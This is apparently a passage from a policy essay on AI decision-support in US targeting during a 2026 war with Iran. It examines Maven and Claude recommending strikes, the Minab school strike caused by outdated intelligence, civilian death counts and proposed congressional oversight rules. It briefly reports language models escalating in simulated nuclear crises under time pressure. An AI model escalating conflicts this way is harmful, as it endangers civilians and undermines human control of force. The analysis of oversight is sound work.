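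Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, was more specific the next day, though he was speaking at a conference held by Palantir. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Stanley said staff used Maven in Iran for everything from combining intelligence to choosing a unit and its weapons. Klare adds that users could rank targets by strategic importance and that the system could turn damage reports into new target lists within minutes.

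Much of the rest is inference. Pigman (2026) reports in *AI at war* that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven performed in the war, and writes that one could assume it had played a central role because the strikes came so fast. Airwars made a similar inference from the number of targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco relied on media reports and CENTCOM's own statements. The inference is plausible, but other causes could have produced the pace, so it does not prove AI's role.

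An Army artillery targeter who used the software told Manson that he was sceptical at first but came round, and eventually found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared. He could see little of why the software had flagged them. GZERO Media's summary does not say that he took part in the Iran war, and one man's recollection does not provide an error rate. If nearly all the targets were correct, accepting nearly all of them was right, but without seeing the reasons he might have accepted a wrong one just as readily.

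### Preparation, forces and orders

Caine described the fastest day of the campaign as the result of months, and in some cases years, of deliberate planning. In the 30 days before the attack, the United States moved hundreds of fighters, dozens of refuelling tankers and two aircraft-carrier groups into place. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury* quotes CENTCOM's description of the "largest regional concentration of American military firepower in a generation". More than 100 aircraft launched in the first wave, while ships fired Tomahawk cruise missiles.

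The orders also called for speed. President Trump's message approving the operation included the words "No aborts", and Caine described a "massive, overwhelming attack" meant to leave Iran's commanders dazed and confused. At the same briefing, Defense Secretary Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement". Trump presumably meant that the operation as a whole would go ahead, and his message could not cancel the legal duty to call off an unlawful strike. But it would have given little encouragement to an officer who doubted one target among a thousand and wanted to ask for another day.

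After the first day, the pace depended on the supply of weapons and the state of Iran's air defences. CSIS thinks that CENTCOM slowed down to save long-range missiles costing about $3.5 million each. Between days 7 and 10, with much of Iran's air defence gone, aircraft could fly close enough to drop guided bombs that cost less than $100,000, and the pace rose again.

The 2025 Yemen campaign helps test whether AI determined the pace of strikes in Iran. CENTCOM already had Maven in 2024, and Klare dates the addition of Claude to late that year, yet American forces struck about 20 targets a day in Yemen in 2025. Maven may have improved between the two campaigns, but Iran also had far more targets, and the United States sent a much larger force.

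AI may still have contributed a good deal. Staff could have used Maven to update the old target list before the war, and to assign aircraft and missiles to over 1,000 targets for a single day of strikes. The public evidence suggests that the orders given and the forces available account for the large number of strikes, and that AI probably let fewer people prepare them.

### Counts of the dead

Human Rights Activists in Iran (HRA), a group now based in Washington and The Hague, has the most carefully checked count of civilian deaths. Its contacts inside the country send reports, and it includes a death only if at least two independent sources agree on details such as time and place. It keeps official Iranian figures separate. *The Sound of Explosions Did Not Stop* (2026), which HRA wrote with Airwars and the Center for Civilians in Conflict, reports that American and Israeli strikes had killed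 at least 1,443 civilians, including 217 children, by 23 March. The true number is probably higher, because internet traffic had fallen to about 1 percent of normal, which would have made many deaths hard to confirm.

By 7 April the group's news agency had documented 3,636 deaths, 1,701 of them civilian, according to Khaleej Times' *Iran war escalation raises concern over civilian death toll* (2026). Common Dreams' *Vance Says US 'Never Targets Civilians'* adds that the agency could not classify another 714 of them as civilian or military. Civilians therefore made up between 47 and 66 percent of the recorded dead, depending on how many of those 714 were civilians.

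Other counts differ widely. Hengaw, a Kurdish human rights group cited by ACLED's *Daily updates on the conflict unfolding in Iran and the wider region*, reported 5,900 deaths in the first 21 days, including 595 civilians (about 10 percent). HRA's civilian figure for nearly the same period is more than twice as high. The two groups may classify police or members of state militias differently, and HRA's two-source rule may exclude many soldiers whose deaths the state kept quiet. Truthout's *Nearly 1,300 Schools, 210 Health Centers Damaged in Iran* cites a UN figure of over 3,400 civilians killed by the end of June. That is close to HRA's total death count, so it may include combatants.

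The largest damage figures come from Iranian organisations. By mid-March the Iranian Red Crescent had reported damage to more than 20,000 non-military buildings, over 17,000 of them residential. By 23 March HRA had verified damage to 129 residential buildings, 60 hospitals or medical centres and 44 schools. Rescue workers can see far more damage than a monitoring group can confirm from abroad, but the Iranian government controls information closely and benefits from high figures. HRA's figures are better used as a minimum, and the Red Crescent's as a rough guide to how much damage HRA may have missed.

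None of these death counts covers the renewed fighting later in the year. American forces bombed Iran on 13 consecutive nights in July. They bombed it again in September, when an attack killed at least four people at a wedding near the Strait of Hormuz.

### Did more strikes mean more deaths?

Human Rights Activists in Iran and Airwars both worry that a very high tempo leaves too little time for checks. Their most striking example is 9 March, when almost 400 strikes killed at least 252 civilians, nearly as many as the 258 Airwars recorded in all 52 days of the Yemen campaign. Airwars also found at least 12 incidents by 20 March that each reportedly killed ten or more civilians. There were fewer than 260 such incidents in eight years of American bombing in Iraq and Syria, so the daily rate in Iran was about six times as high.

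The timing of the deaths fits the argument less well. HRA recorded fewer civilian deaths on the first day than on 9 March, although the first day had several times as many targets as 9 March had strikes. Its count grew by about 60 a day up to 23 March and about 17 a day over the next 15 days, although the American pace hardly changed. Israel may have slowed down, confirmation of later deaths may have lagged, and by then about 3.2 million people had reportedly left their homes. Civilian deaths may have depended more on where the bombs fell and who was still there than on how many targets the force struck each day.

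ACLED, which collects data on armed conflicts, sorted the harm up to 31 March by the attackers' intended target. In just under 100 cases, the blast from a strike on a police station, militia post or other state site harmed civilians or damaged buildings nearby. Many of those sites were already empty. Nearly 50 cases were attempts to kill officials or scientists in residential buildings, and nearly 40 were direct strikes on civilian places that security forces had taken over or that also had a military use. ACLED concluded that most harm occurred around military, security and state-linked sites. Amnesty International (2026) has called for war-crimes investigations into attacks on crowded parts of Tehran in March.

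These patterns suggest that better object recognition would have prevented only some of the harm, since many of the buildings identified as police stations were in fact police stations. A final check might have shown that a building had no police in it, but hurried staff are likely to skip such a check.

HRA found that 77 percent of the 6,324 incidents it verified in the first 40 days involved civilian harm or damage to civilian objects. This conclusion looks harsher partly because a broken window in a nearby house may count as damage. People are also more likely to report a strike that damages their street than one on a remote missile base, so the percentage does not apply to all strikes.

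Dividing civilian deaths by targets would give a misleading figure for harm per strike, because the deaths include those from Israeli strikes while the targets are only those struck by the US. HRA's count of 1,701 civilians killed and CENTCOM's count of 13,000 targets give 13 deaths per 100 targets, half the rate in Yemen by Airwars' figures. If Israel struck at least as many targets as the US, the rate falls below seven. If all 714 unclassified people were civilians, the rate rises by about two-fifths.

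The available data cannot show whether AI made the average American strike safer or more dangerous for civilians, and no adjustment can fix this. The two militaries have not published which of them carried out each strike, and they use many of the same munitions, so investigators often cannot tell whose bomb killed someone. The number of targets also depends on whether a base counts as one target or eight.

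### The sports hall at Lamerd

On the first day of the war, missiles hit homes and a sports hall where students were training in the southern city of Lamerd, a few hundred kilometres from the better-known attack on a school in Minab. HRA and Airwars initially reported 21 civilians killed, three of them children, and 110 injured. Airwars' later record lists 21 to 23 deaths, including at least seven children, and 100 to 170 injuries from three apparent missile strikes, according to EconoTimes' *Airwars Lists 21 to 23 Civilian Deaths in Disputed Iran Strike* (2026).

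An independent fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council attributed the attack on Lamerd to the United States. It identified the weapon as the Precision Strike Missile, which only the United States possesses, as TRT Haber's *BM uzmanları* explains. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission found the missiles scattered tungsten pellets over a "clearly identifiable sports complex and residential area". The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. CENTCOM says American forces did not strike Lamerd that day and disputes the identification of the missile. The State Department rejected the report.

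The hall stood next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but a BBC study of satellite images found no clear damage to the base. The missiles may have missed, or planners may have had the wrong coordinates or mistaken the hall for part of the base. A longer review could have caught a wrong coordinate or an outdated label, but it would not have kept a missile from going astray. The choice of weapon mattered in any case, because pellets that spread over a wide area could have endangered people in the hall even if the missiles had hit the base.

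Planners probably chose the opening day's targets well in advance, so the pace of the war would not have cut short their original work. They may still have lacked the staff to recheck more than 1,000 targets before a single day of strikes. Nobody has shown that AI helped choose the target at Lamerd. As long as CENTCOM denies the attack, it is unlikely to explain who checked the target or for how long.

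## The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the day of the attack on Lamerd, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a city of about 76,000 people near the Strait of Hormuz. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. For this strike, there is a detailed account of how the target was put on the list and what part AI may have played.

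Most of the account comes from a Bloomberg investigation of September 2026, which NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises at length. Bloomberg spoke to more than two dozen current and former American officials, including people involved in the Pentagon's own inquiry. All spoke anonymously, and the Pentagon has not released the inquiry's findings, so outsiders cannot check their accounts against the documents. Some officials may also have had an interest in blaming the software for a target they had approved, or in blaming cuts to civilian-protection staff that they had opposed. The claim about outdated data is better supported, because commercial satellite images show the school and the New York Times had reported the same error months earlier.

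### How many people died

Published death tolls range from just over 150 to more than 200. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* repeats Bloomberg's figure of more than 150, including at least 123 children. According to the Iranian news agency Mehr, Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman who tried to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth in November, counted at least 156 dead, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents trying to get their children out, a school driver and a pharmacy technician from a nearby clinic. The 156 also includes the unborn child of a teacher who was six months pregnant.

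Iranian figures are mostly higher. Press TV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026) reports 168 civilians killed, while Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175* cites Iranian authorities for a count of 175 dead, including 168 schoolgirls. Someone may have mistaken a total of 168 for the number of girls, since later counts include only about 120 children. FOX 4's *Hegseth impeachment vote looms in the House* gives more than 200 when describing Massie's resolution, while CBS News' *Why is Hegseth facing impeachment?* describes the same resolution but gives roughly 170, citing Iranian media.

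Minab was exceptional even by the lowest figures. Human Rights Activists in Iran counted 217 children killed in the whole war up to 23 March. If that count and Bloomberg's are both about right, the strike on the school killed more than half of those children.

### A school on former military land

The two-storey school stood beside a military base, on land that had belonged to a naval unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to NDTV, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The main American intelligence database for targeting still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility nine years after the walls went up.

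The New York Times, quoted by FlowingData, reported that officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM) created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data while planning strikes on the base next to the school. The missiles therefore hit the place the officers had chosen, but the officers were wrong about what stood there. A collateral damage estimate would not have revealed that error.

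An accurate database entry would probably have prevented the strike without any other change. The planners could still have attacked the base, and would have given up only one site out of more than 1,000.

It is less clear how old the pictures were. NDTV cites a June New York Times report that staff had used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. But imagery of that age would date from about 2019, when the walls and the pitch were already there. The image may have been older than reported or too coarse to show the markings, in which case a newer or sharper one would have helped. Or the building may have been visible but nobody recognised it as a school, in which case an analyst needed to look again. A football pitch alone is weak evidence of a school, since soldiers also play football, but play markings and a separate entrance should have raised questions.

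### The analyst's note

At least one American analyst noticed the changes in 2019. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the analyst recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official target database.

The note had already gone unused for about seven years, so more time before the strike would not have solved this problem by itself. Because American forces vet only some targets, doubts have to reach the people who choose which targets to vet. At Minab, somebody had recorded good grounds for doubt where those people were unlikely to see them.

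A better connection between the two systems could have stopped the strike. It is unclear whether the analyst's tool was one of the sources that fed Maven. If it was not, adding it might have shown the note to anyone who opened the target's file. If it was, either the software failed to show the note or the staff failed to read it.

### From the database to the first day's targets

Before the war, planners wanted targets whose loss would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Sites belonging to the Revolutionary Guards' navy ranked high because that navy can disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. Officials told Bloomberg that the Minab site was entered into Maven with the other candidates and was among the targets the system recommended for the first day. The old label therefore made the school look like an urgent target as well as a lawful one.

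It is unclear how much AI contributed to that recommendation. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but this does not establish that Claude chose or ranked the school. Someone sorting a spreadsheet for naval sites near the strait could also have put Minab near the top. The New Indian Express concludes from the available reporting that there is no evidence that an AI system independently decided to attack a school.

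Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the target, and their confidence in the military label reportedly stayed high throughout. Several reviews add little protection if they all rely on the same record. Suppose four reviewers each have a 50 percent chance of spotting a false label. If they check separate evidence and their errors are independent, all four will miss it only about 6 percent of the time. That figure stays close to 50 percent if they all read only the same database entry. At Minab, one reviewer with a recent photograph would have been more useful than several who relied on the file.

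### A few days for the final checks

General Caine said planning for the opening attack had taken months or years, but officials cited by Bloomberg described a much shorter final stage, because the Trump administration ordered an overwhelming assault in the last days of February. The New Indian Express reported that talks with Iran had just collapsed and that staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets. Both accounts could be true if the site had been on file for years but staff rushed its final review.

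Laurie Blank, a special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office from 2022 to 2024, told Bloomberg that "haste can lead to errors". She thought haste was harder to justify when targets were chosen in advance, especially if a country started the operation by choice. The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries believed that waiting could kill them. But at Minab the United States had set its own deadline, and planners could probably have postponed striking a single doubtful site with little harm to the operation.

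A few more days might have saved the school if staff had used them to compare each target's description with a recent satellite image. If each comparison took ten minutes, 21 analysts could check 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift. Even a rushed schedule might have had room for that, but someone would have had to order the check for every target, including those that nobody doubted. If staff had spent three extra weeks rereading the same files, the school would probably have stayed on the list. Haste would be more clearly to blame if commanders had normally required a recent image and dropped that check to save time.

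The attack came while children were in the building, at about 10:45 a.m. local time according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) or around 11:15 according to Mehr. The same missiles would probably have killed far fewer people at night, but planners who thought they were attacking a naval facility had no reason to wait for pupils to go home. Tactical patience could have helped earlier, because watching the gate on one school morning would have shown children arriving. Such surveillance might have been difficult before the war, when American drones could not fly freely over Iran, though satellites could still take new pictures.

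### Relying on Maven to flag old data

Officials told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM personnel expected Maven to warn them when the intelligence behind a target was outdated or inconsistent, though it is unclear why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users of such tools often come to expect things that are not in the contract.

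At Minab, staff may have treated the absence of a warning as evidence that the target was sound. That inference is reasonable only if the software would have warned them of a problem. Relying on the absence of a warning differs from the automation bias in the experiments on cadets and simulated drone strikes, where participants accepted wrong advice.

In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 targets have outdated labels. If software checks all the targets and catches 80 percent of the outdated labels, ten remain among the targets without a warning, or about 1 percent. If the software does not check for outdated labels, all 50 remain. Staff see a screen with no warning in either case, so they can easily believe the labels were checked when they were not.

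Extra review time could have made little difference to staff who believed that Maven had already done the check. Telling them clearly what Maven did not check would have taken little effort and might have led someone to look at the site again. Software that did perform the check might have stopped the strike if it had access to a recent image or the 2019 note.

### No review by civilian-harm staff

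No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site before the strike, officials told Bloomberg. The Pentagon had cut CENTCOM's team from ten people to one, and the procedure did not require such a review. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that, under a strategy the Pentagon adopted in 2022, staff were supposed to map where civilians were in real time and analyse the risks in depth before an attack. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year. They were judging the whole year's operations, so their view is weaker evidence about this one strike.

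Even a full team of specialists might have missed the school in Minab. If each specialist worked 36 hours over three days, one could spend about two minutes on each of 1,000 targets, and ten could spend about 22 minutes on each. They would probably have concentrated on the targets where a strike looked most dangerous to civilians, and a site confidently labelled as military might not have been among them.

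Still, specialists in civilian harm have a different job from the people who prepare targets. They look for civilians near a proposed strike, and a school beside a military base would be one of the first things they checked for. This school had operated openly for years. Of the safeguards the Pentagon had already designed, a review by these specialists probably had the best chance of catching the error, if it had covered this site. The specialists would have needed enough time and a source other than the targeting database.

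### Old records or new software

Some people think outdated data was a bigger problem than AI. Wes Bryant, a former adviser at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, argues in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* that the military may have used data more than ten years old without checking what was at the site. Briefly's *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, an extract from an essay, also blames a Defense Intelligence Agency database that nobody had updated after the building became a school.

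The evidence for this view is strong. The false label was in the records years before the war, and an officer using paper files could have chosen the same target. The officials cited by Bloomberg also blame old data, so the disagreement is mostly about whether AI made the error more likely to go uncorrected.

It may have done so in two ways. Staff who expected Maven to find bad data had less reason to look for it themselves. AI may also have lengthened the first day's list, and a shorter list might have left Minab out. This second effect is speculative, because naval sites ranked high and a force with years to prepare could have built a long list by hand.

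Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. If the contract did not require Maven to check the underlying intelligence, the company has a good defence against the charge that its product malfunctioned. But software can work as designed and still contribute to an error, as Aegis did on the Vincennes, where its large screens did not show altitude. Staff may be more likely to trust an old label if the screen does not show the age of the evidence. It is unclear what Maven displayed about the age of the Minab data.

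### Palantir's checks after the strike

After the strike, Palantir reportedly gave Maven new functions that "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target" and are supposed to flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human reviewers may have missed. Hindustan Times attributes this description to a source in Bloomberg's report. Adding the functions suggests that Palantir considered such checks possible, though it is not an admission of fault.

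Minab would have been a fairly easy case for software of this kind. It could have compared the date of the military label with newer evidence and alerted a reviewer to the walls, the play markings or the analyst's note. Lewis and Ilachinski had proposed a similar comparison of old and new images in 2022. The software would still have missed the error if it had checked only the main database, where every entry apparently listed the site as military.

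Such a checker could also help a force make better use of a short review period. In a hypothetical example, 20 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and the software flags 18 of them along with 98 of the 980 correct ones. Spending half an hour on each of the 116 flagged targets would take reviewers 58 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 1,000. But the software misses two wrong targets, and staff may examine those even less carefully than before.

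Palantir has not published how many errors the new functions catch or how many false alarms they raise. The Pentagon could test the functions by planting known errors, such as schools and clinics with outdated military labels, among real target files. It would also need to record whether reviewers cancel the flagged targets, because the warnings won't protect anyone if busy officers dismiss them.

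### The UN mission and the American reply

The UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime in Minab, and reached the same conclusion about Lamerd. According to NDTV, the mission said the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" that the Minab site was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

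The satellite images provide considerable support for the finding about verification. Anyone could buy images showing that the site had changed, so checking it was feasible in the ordinary sense, even if staff had only days to check more than 1,000 targets. The government also chose when to begin, so a shortage of time is a weak excuse.

The war-crime conclusion is harder to assess. An honest mistake about a target is not usually a war crime, so the conclusion depends largely on what the people involved knew and which risks they ignored. Officers who trusted a false label may have been careless without being criminals. The finding would be stronger if commanders knew that the database was unreliable and went ahead anyway. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is also a lower standard than a criminal court needs to convict. Hindustan Times notes that the mission's report is not binding but could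 contribute to later legal cases.

The State Department rejected the mission's report. Hegseth had told the television programme *60 Minutes* in March that American forces "never target civilians". His statement denies a deliberate attack on civilians but does not address the finding that the United States failed to verify what it was attacking. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reports that President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. On 14 July he told Fox News that nobody might ever be able to say what had happened. But officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. CBS News reported in November that the government had still not directly accepted responsibility.

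### The unreleased investigation

The Pentagon began its formal investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report. The investigation was in its final stages by 19 June, according to KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). CNN reported in July that the Pentagon had delayed a separate review of the intelligence behind the strike. That delay could matter for other targets, because American forces were still bombing Iran that month and the same database may have contained other outdated entries.

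In October, The Straits Times carried a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold back the findings until at least after the midterm elections. Officials said the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon said publicly that it was still going on. When a reporter asked Hegseth on 20 October what he had to say to the families, he replied that the Pentagon would release the investigation "when it's time" (Rupar, 2026).

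As of early December, the Pentagon did not appear to have published the findings, and Congress was still negotiating a defence bill that might compel their release. The Democrats, who won the elections on 3 November, have promised their own investigations into Hegseth's time in office.

Families of American soldiers have learned more about a different attack in the same war. In mid-November the Army briefed at least three families on its inquiry into an Iranian drone strike that killed six soldiers in Kuwait, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. CBS News obtained a heavily redacted copy of the nearly 400-page report. A similarly redacted report on Minab could withhold intelligence sources and still disclose the date of the last image staff examined, how long they spent on the target, and whether Maven displayed any warning.

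## Rules and proposals to protect time for judgement

The main American policy on human control of weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first published in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" for autonomous weapons, such as a missile that picks its own target. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has chosen. It does not cover decision-support systems, such as software that recommends a target for an ordinary missile. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways trace this gap to what they consider a flawed assumption, that software preserves human judgement if it only shapes a decision and a person carries it out.

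Even for weapons, the Pentagon has never clearly defined "appropriate levels", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). One commander could require an hour's review, while another could accept 20 seconds.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

The Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy of 2026 treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than fielding imperfect AI. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that President Trump went further on 5 June, ordering the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. The argument for speed is reasonable if an enemy is adopting similar software, but it is mostly about how fast the Pentagon should buy and field AI. A force could install new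 software within a month and still give each target an hour of review.

The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, but only the 2018 edition is public. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes the new text. The doctrine says AI is expected to "increase the tempo of operations" and foresees systems in which AI starts an action while a person monitors it, whereas at present a person starts the action. It warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide any. It does include new material on reducing civilian harm. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

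If officers only monitored strikes instead of approving each one, a strike would go ahead unless an officer stopped it. Busy officers would then let more strikes through, rather than delaying them as they do when their approval is required.

The 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm placed specialists in the commands that run operations and set up the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to study incidents and advise commanders. The plan did not guarantee that a specialist would look at each target, and the Pentagon had cut most of Central Command's team before the strike on Minab. Later proposals in Congress are meant to give this work a firmer legal basis.

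### Defence bills in Congress

Congress sets policy for the Pentagon through an annual defence authorisation act. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that the act for fiscal 2026 required a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to test targeting software before that framework is complete. They want some of the tests done under time pressure, because language models in simulated nuclear crises tended to escalate when time was short.

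For fiscal 2027, the House and Senate armed services committees each drafted new rules on military AI. The House committee's plan applies most clearly to decision support, because it covers AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). The Senate committee's text draws on a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and on Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026). Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced a narrower measure (Axios, *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, 2026). Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act* (2026) also addresses decision support.

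| Proposal | Main requirement | Does it reach decision support? | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House committee text | Pentagon guidelines for AI used in planning, target development, choosing weapons and recommending attacks | Yes, explicitly | Committee approved its defence bill 44–12; the House passed the bill 216–212 on 22 July |
| Senate committee text | Human judgement, supervision, a means of stopping the system, and records of target selection | Partly; the wording mostly fits weapons | Committee approved its defence bill 18–9; an attempt to open debate failed 50–46 on 14 July |
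| Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs | Commanders must verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for five years; missile defence is exempt | Yes | Introduced in July |
| Gillibrand | Special controls on high-consequence uses of AI | Yes, including time-sensitive decision support | Introduced on 2 June |

None of this was law in early December. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise between the two defence bills, according to a 17 November briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout* (2026). If Congress does not pass a final version before 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the Democrats, who won both chambers in November, will start again. In Defense Daily's *Kaine*, Senator Tim Kaine predicted that Congress would settle the defence bill and the Pentagon's budget at the same time. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026)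 reported that lawmakers were still trying to add chip export restrictions to the final bill. The negotiators also had to decide whether to make the Pentagon release its Minab investigation.

Kelly's amendment to the Senate bill would write the directive's main principle into law. The directive is Pentagon policy, which the Secretary of Defense can rewrite, so a law would limit what could change in the update Trump ordered. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that the amendment would effectively override the president's memorandum. Kelly still voted against the defence bill because of its cost and the administration's conduct of the war with Iran.

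It is less certain that his wording would protect time for judgement. Kelly's own bill covers any AI capability the Pentagon operates, which seems broad enough to include Maven. But it defines "ultimate human responsibility" in relation to a weapon system, and much of the definition concerns a person's ability to supervise, interrupt or end the use of force. Being able to stop a weapon is little help to an officer reviewing a list that contains a wrong target. A person already gives the order to strike when Maven is used, so the Pentagon could argue that it complies even if that person approves each target within seconds.

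Other parts of the bill would do more, requiring that operators have enough information about a system's "decision logic" to understand and oversee it, and that the Pentagon keep records of target selection. However, these design requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the bill requires independent certification and adversarial testing only for weapons that can attack without human supervision, not for decision-support software. The Arms Control Association adds that the Pentagon has asked for a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would do much of the testing under the Senate text.

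Kelly's bill would also create a civilian-harm office under the Secretary of Defense to build protection into planning and targeting, but it sets no minimum staff and does not require a specialist to review any strike. One section of the Senate's defence bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), requires a report on progress with the Pentagon's existing civilian-harm instruction, and this report could at least reveal cuts before the next war. Another section covers oversight of the rules of engagement.

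The bills' emphasis on human approval drew criticism at a congressional hearing on 16 September. Witnesses said that approval by a person may not be enough to ensure human control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The experiments and the testimony from Gaza support their concern. A law that requires a signature but lets the commander set the number of targets and reviewers does little to control how much judgement goes into each signature.

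### The Red Cross and international talks

Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has urged governments to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people, and to limit where, when and against which targets armed forces may use other autonomous weapons. It has not sought a ban on decision-support software, but wants it to inform human judgement without replacing it, and wants users to check its output against other information. The ICRC advisers Stewart and Hinds argue for preserving time for judgement throughout the targeting process. They do not specify a minimum time or a maximum number of targets, so it is hard to tell when a force has ignored their advice.

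The main UN talks, held in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, concern only lethal autonomous weapons. Governments there decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. A treaty limited to these weapons would probably not apply to a platform like Maven, in which a person orders each strike. Some ideas in the talks, such as limiting how many attacks a system makes, would also suit decision support, but governments would have to agree to extend them.

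In December 2024, the UN General Assembly asked governments for their views on military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons, which includes decision support. A declaration on responsible military AI that the United States launched in 2023 also covers decision support and calls for training to reduce automation bias. Neither creates legal duties. For now, the duties that bind a targeting staff using such software are the general ones in the law of war, including the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. What is feasible depends partly on how many reviewers the force has hired, which a government can decide years before a war.

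### A minimum time for each target

One direct way to protect review time would be to set a minimum. For example, a commander could require an analyst, a lawyer and the approving officer each to spend 30 minutes on every planned target before anyone authorises the strike. For 1,000 targets, that would take 1,500 hours. Ten people could finish in 19 eight-hour days, so the rule would be easy to follow for an opening attack that planners prepare over months. If the order to attack comes only three days in advance, the same work would need more than 60 people.

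The evidence that a minimum review time helps on its own is weak. People had plenty of time in the simulated drone strikes and before the real strike in Kabul, and still made serious errors. A tired officer can also leave a file open for 30 minutes while doing something else. A better rule would specify what the reviewer must do in that time, such as opening the newest image, finding its date, and writing down who lives nearby and what the evidence is. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle, but do not say what a careful review involves.

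Commanders would object that a mobile launcher may fire or drive away during those 30 minutes, and people in the city it is aiming at could die. That risk justifies exempting urgent threats, much as the Beyer bill exempts missile defence, but it does not justify exempting all targets. In the war with Iran, a minimum for planned targets alone would have covered about two-thirds of the American total. With the exemption, staff would be tempted to call an ordinary building urgent, and the force would need to track how often they did.

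### A limit on targets per reviewer

A force could instead limit how many targets one person reviews in a shift. With a limit of 16 in eight hours, a reviewer has 30 minutes per target on average, but can spend less on simple targets and more on doubtful ones. The software could enforce this by sending no more targets once a reviewer reaches the limit.

Twenty reviewers could then handle 320 targets a day, which is close to the American average of about 340 in Iran. If each target needs an analyst, a lawyer and an approving officer, the force would need about 60 people. That is far fewer people than serve in two aircraft-carrier groups, but three times as many as work in the Army targeting cell that officials praise for its efficiency.

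No published experiment has tested such a limit on a targeting staff. The case for it rests on arithmetic and on the plausible idea that people's judgement gets worse after hundreds of similar decisions. The Israeli officers' testimony about Gaza supports it indirectly. A fixed limit would also give a junior officer a rule to cite when a superior demands more.

The military objection is that a shortage of reviewers would protect the enemy. If the last reviewer on a shift reaches the limit, a genuine target may survive until the next shift and kill someone. Commanders could keep reviewers in reserve, or override the limit for a particular target and record why. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general who favours oversight by Congress, warns in Air & Space Forces Magazine that controls might cause missed opportunities, and that officials may be slow to loosen them as AI improves. A force could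 answer him by raising the limit whenever tests show that reviewers can handle more targets without missing more errors, though the tests might also show that it should lower the limit.

### Expiry dates for intelligence

The information in a target file could expire. Each claim in the file would carry the date on which someone last confirmed it. After a set period the software would block the target until an analyst attached new evidence. The period could be a year for a remote runway, a month for a building near homes and a few minutes for a person's location. The estimate of civilian harm would need its own date, because people can move into a building that itself has not changed.

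The Minab case is the best evidence for this measure. A yearly check would have given analysts about eight chances to correct the school's label before the war, but one case cannot show how many other errors the rule would catch.

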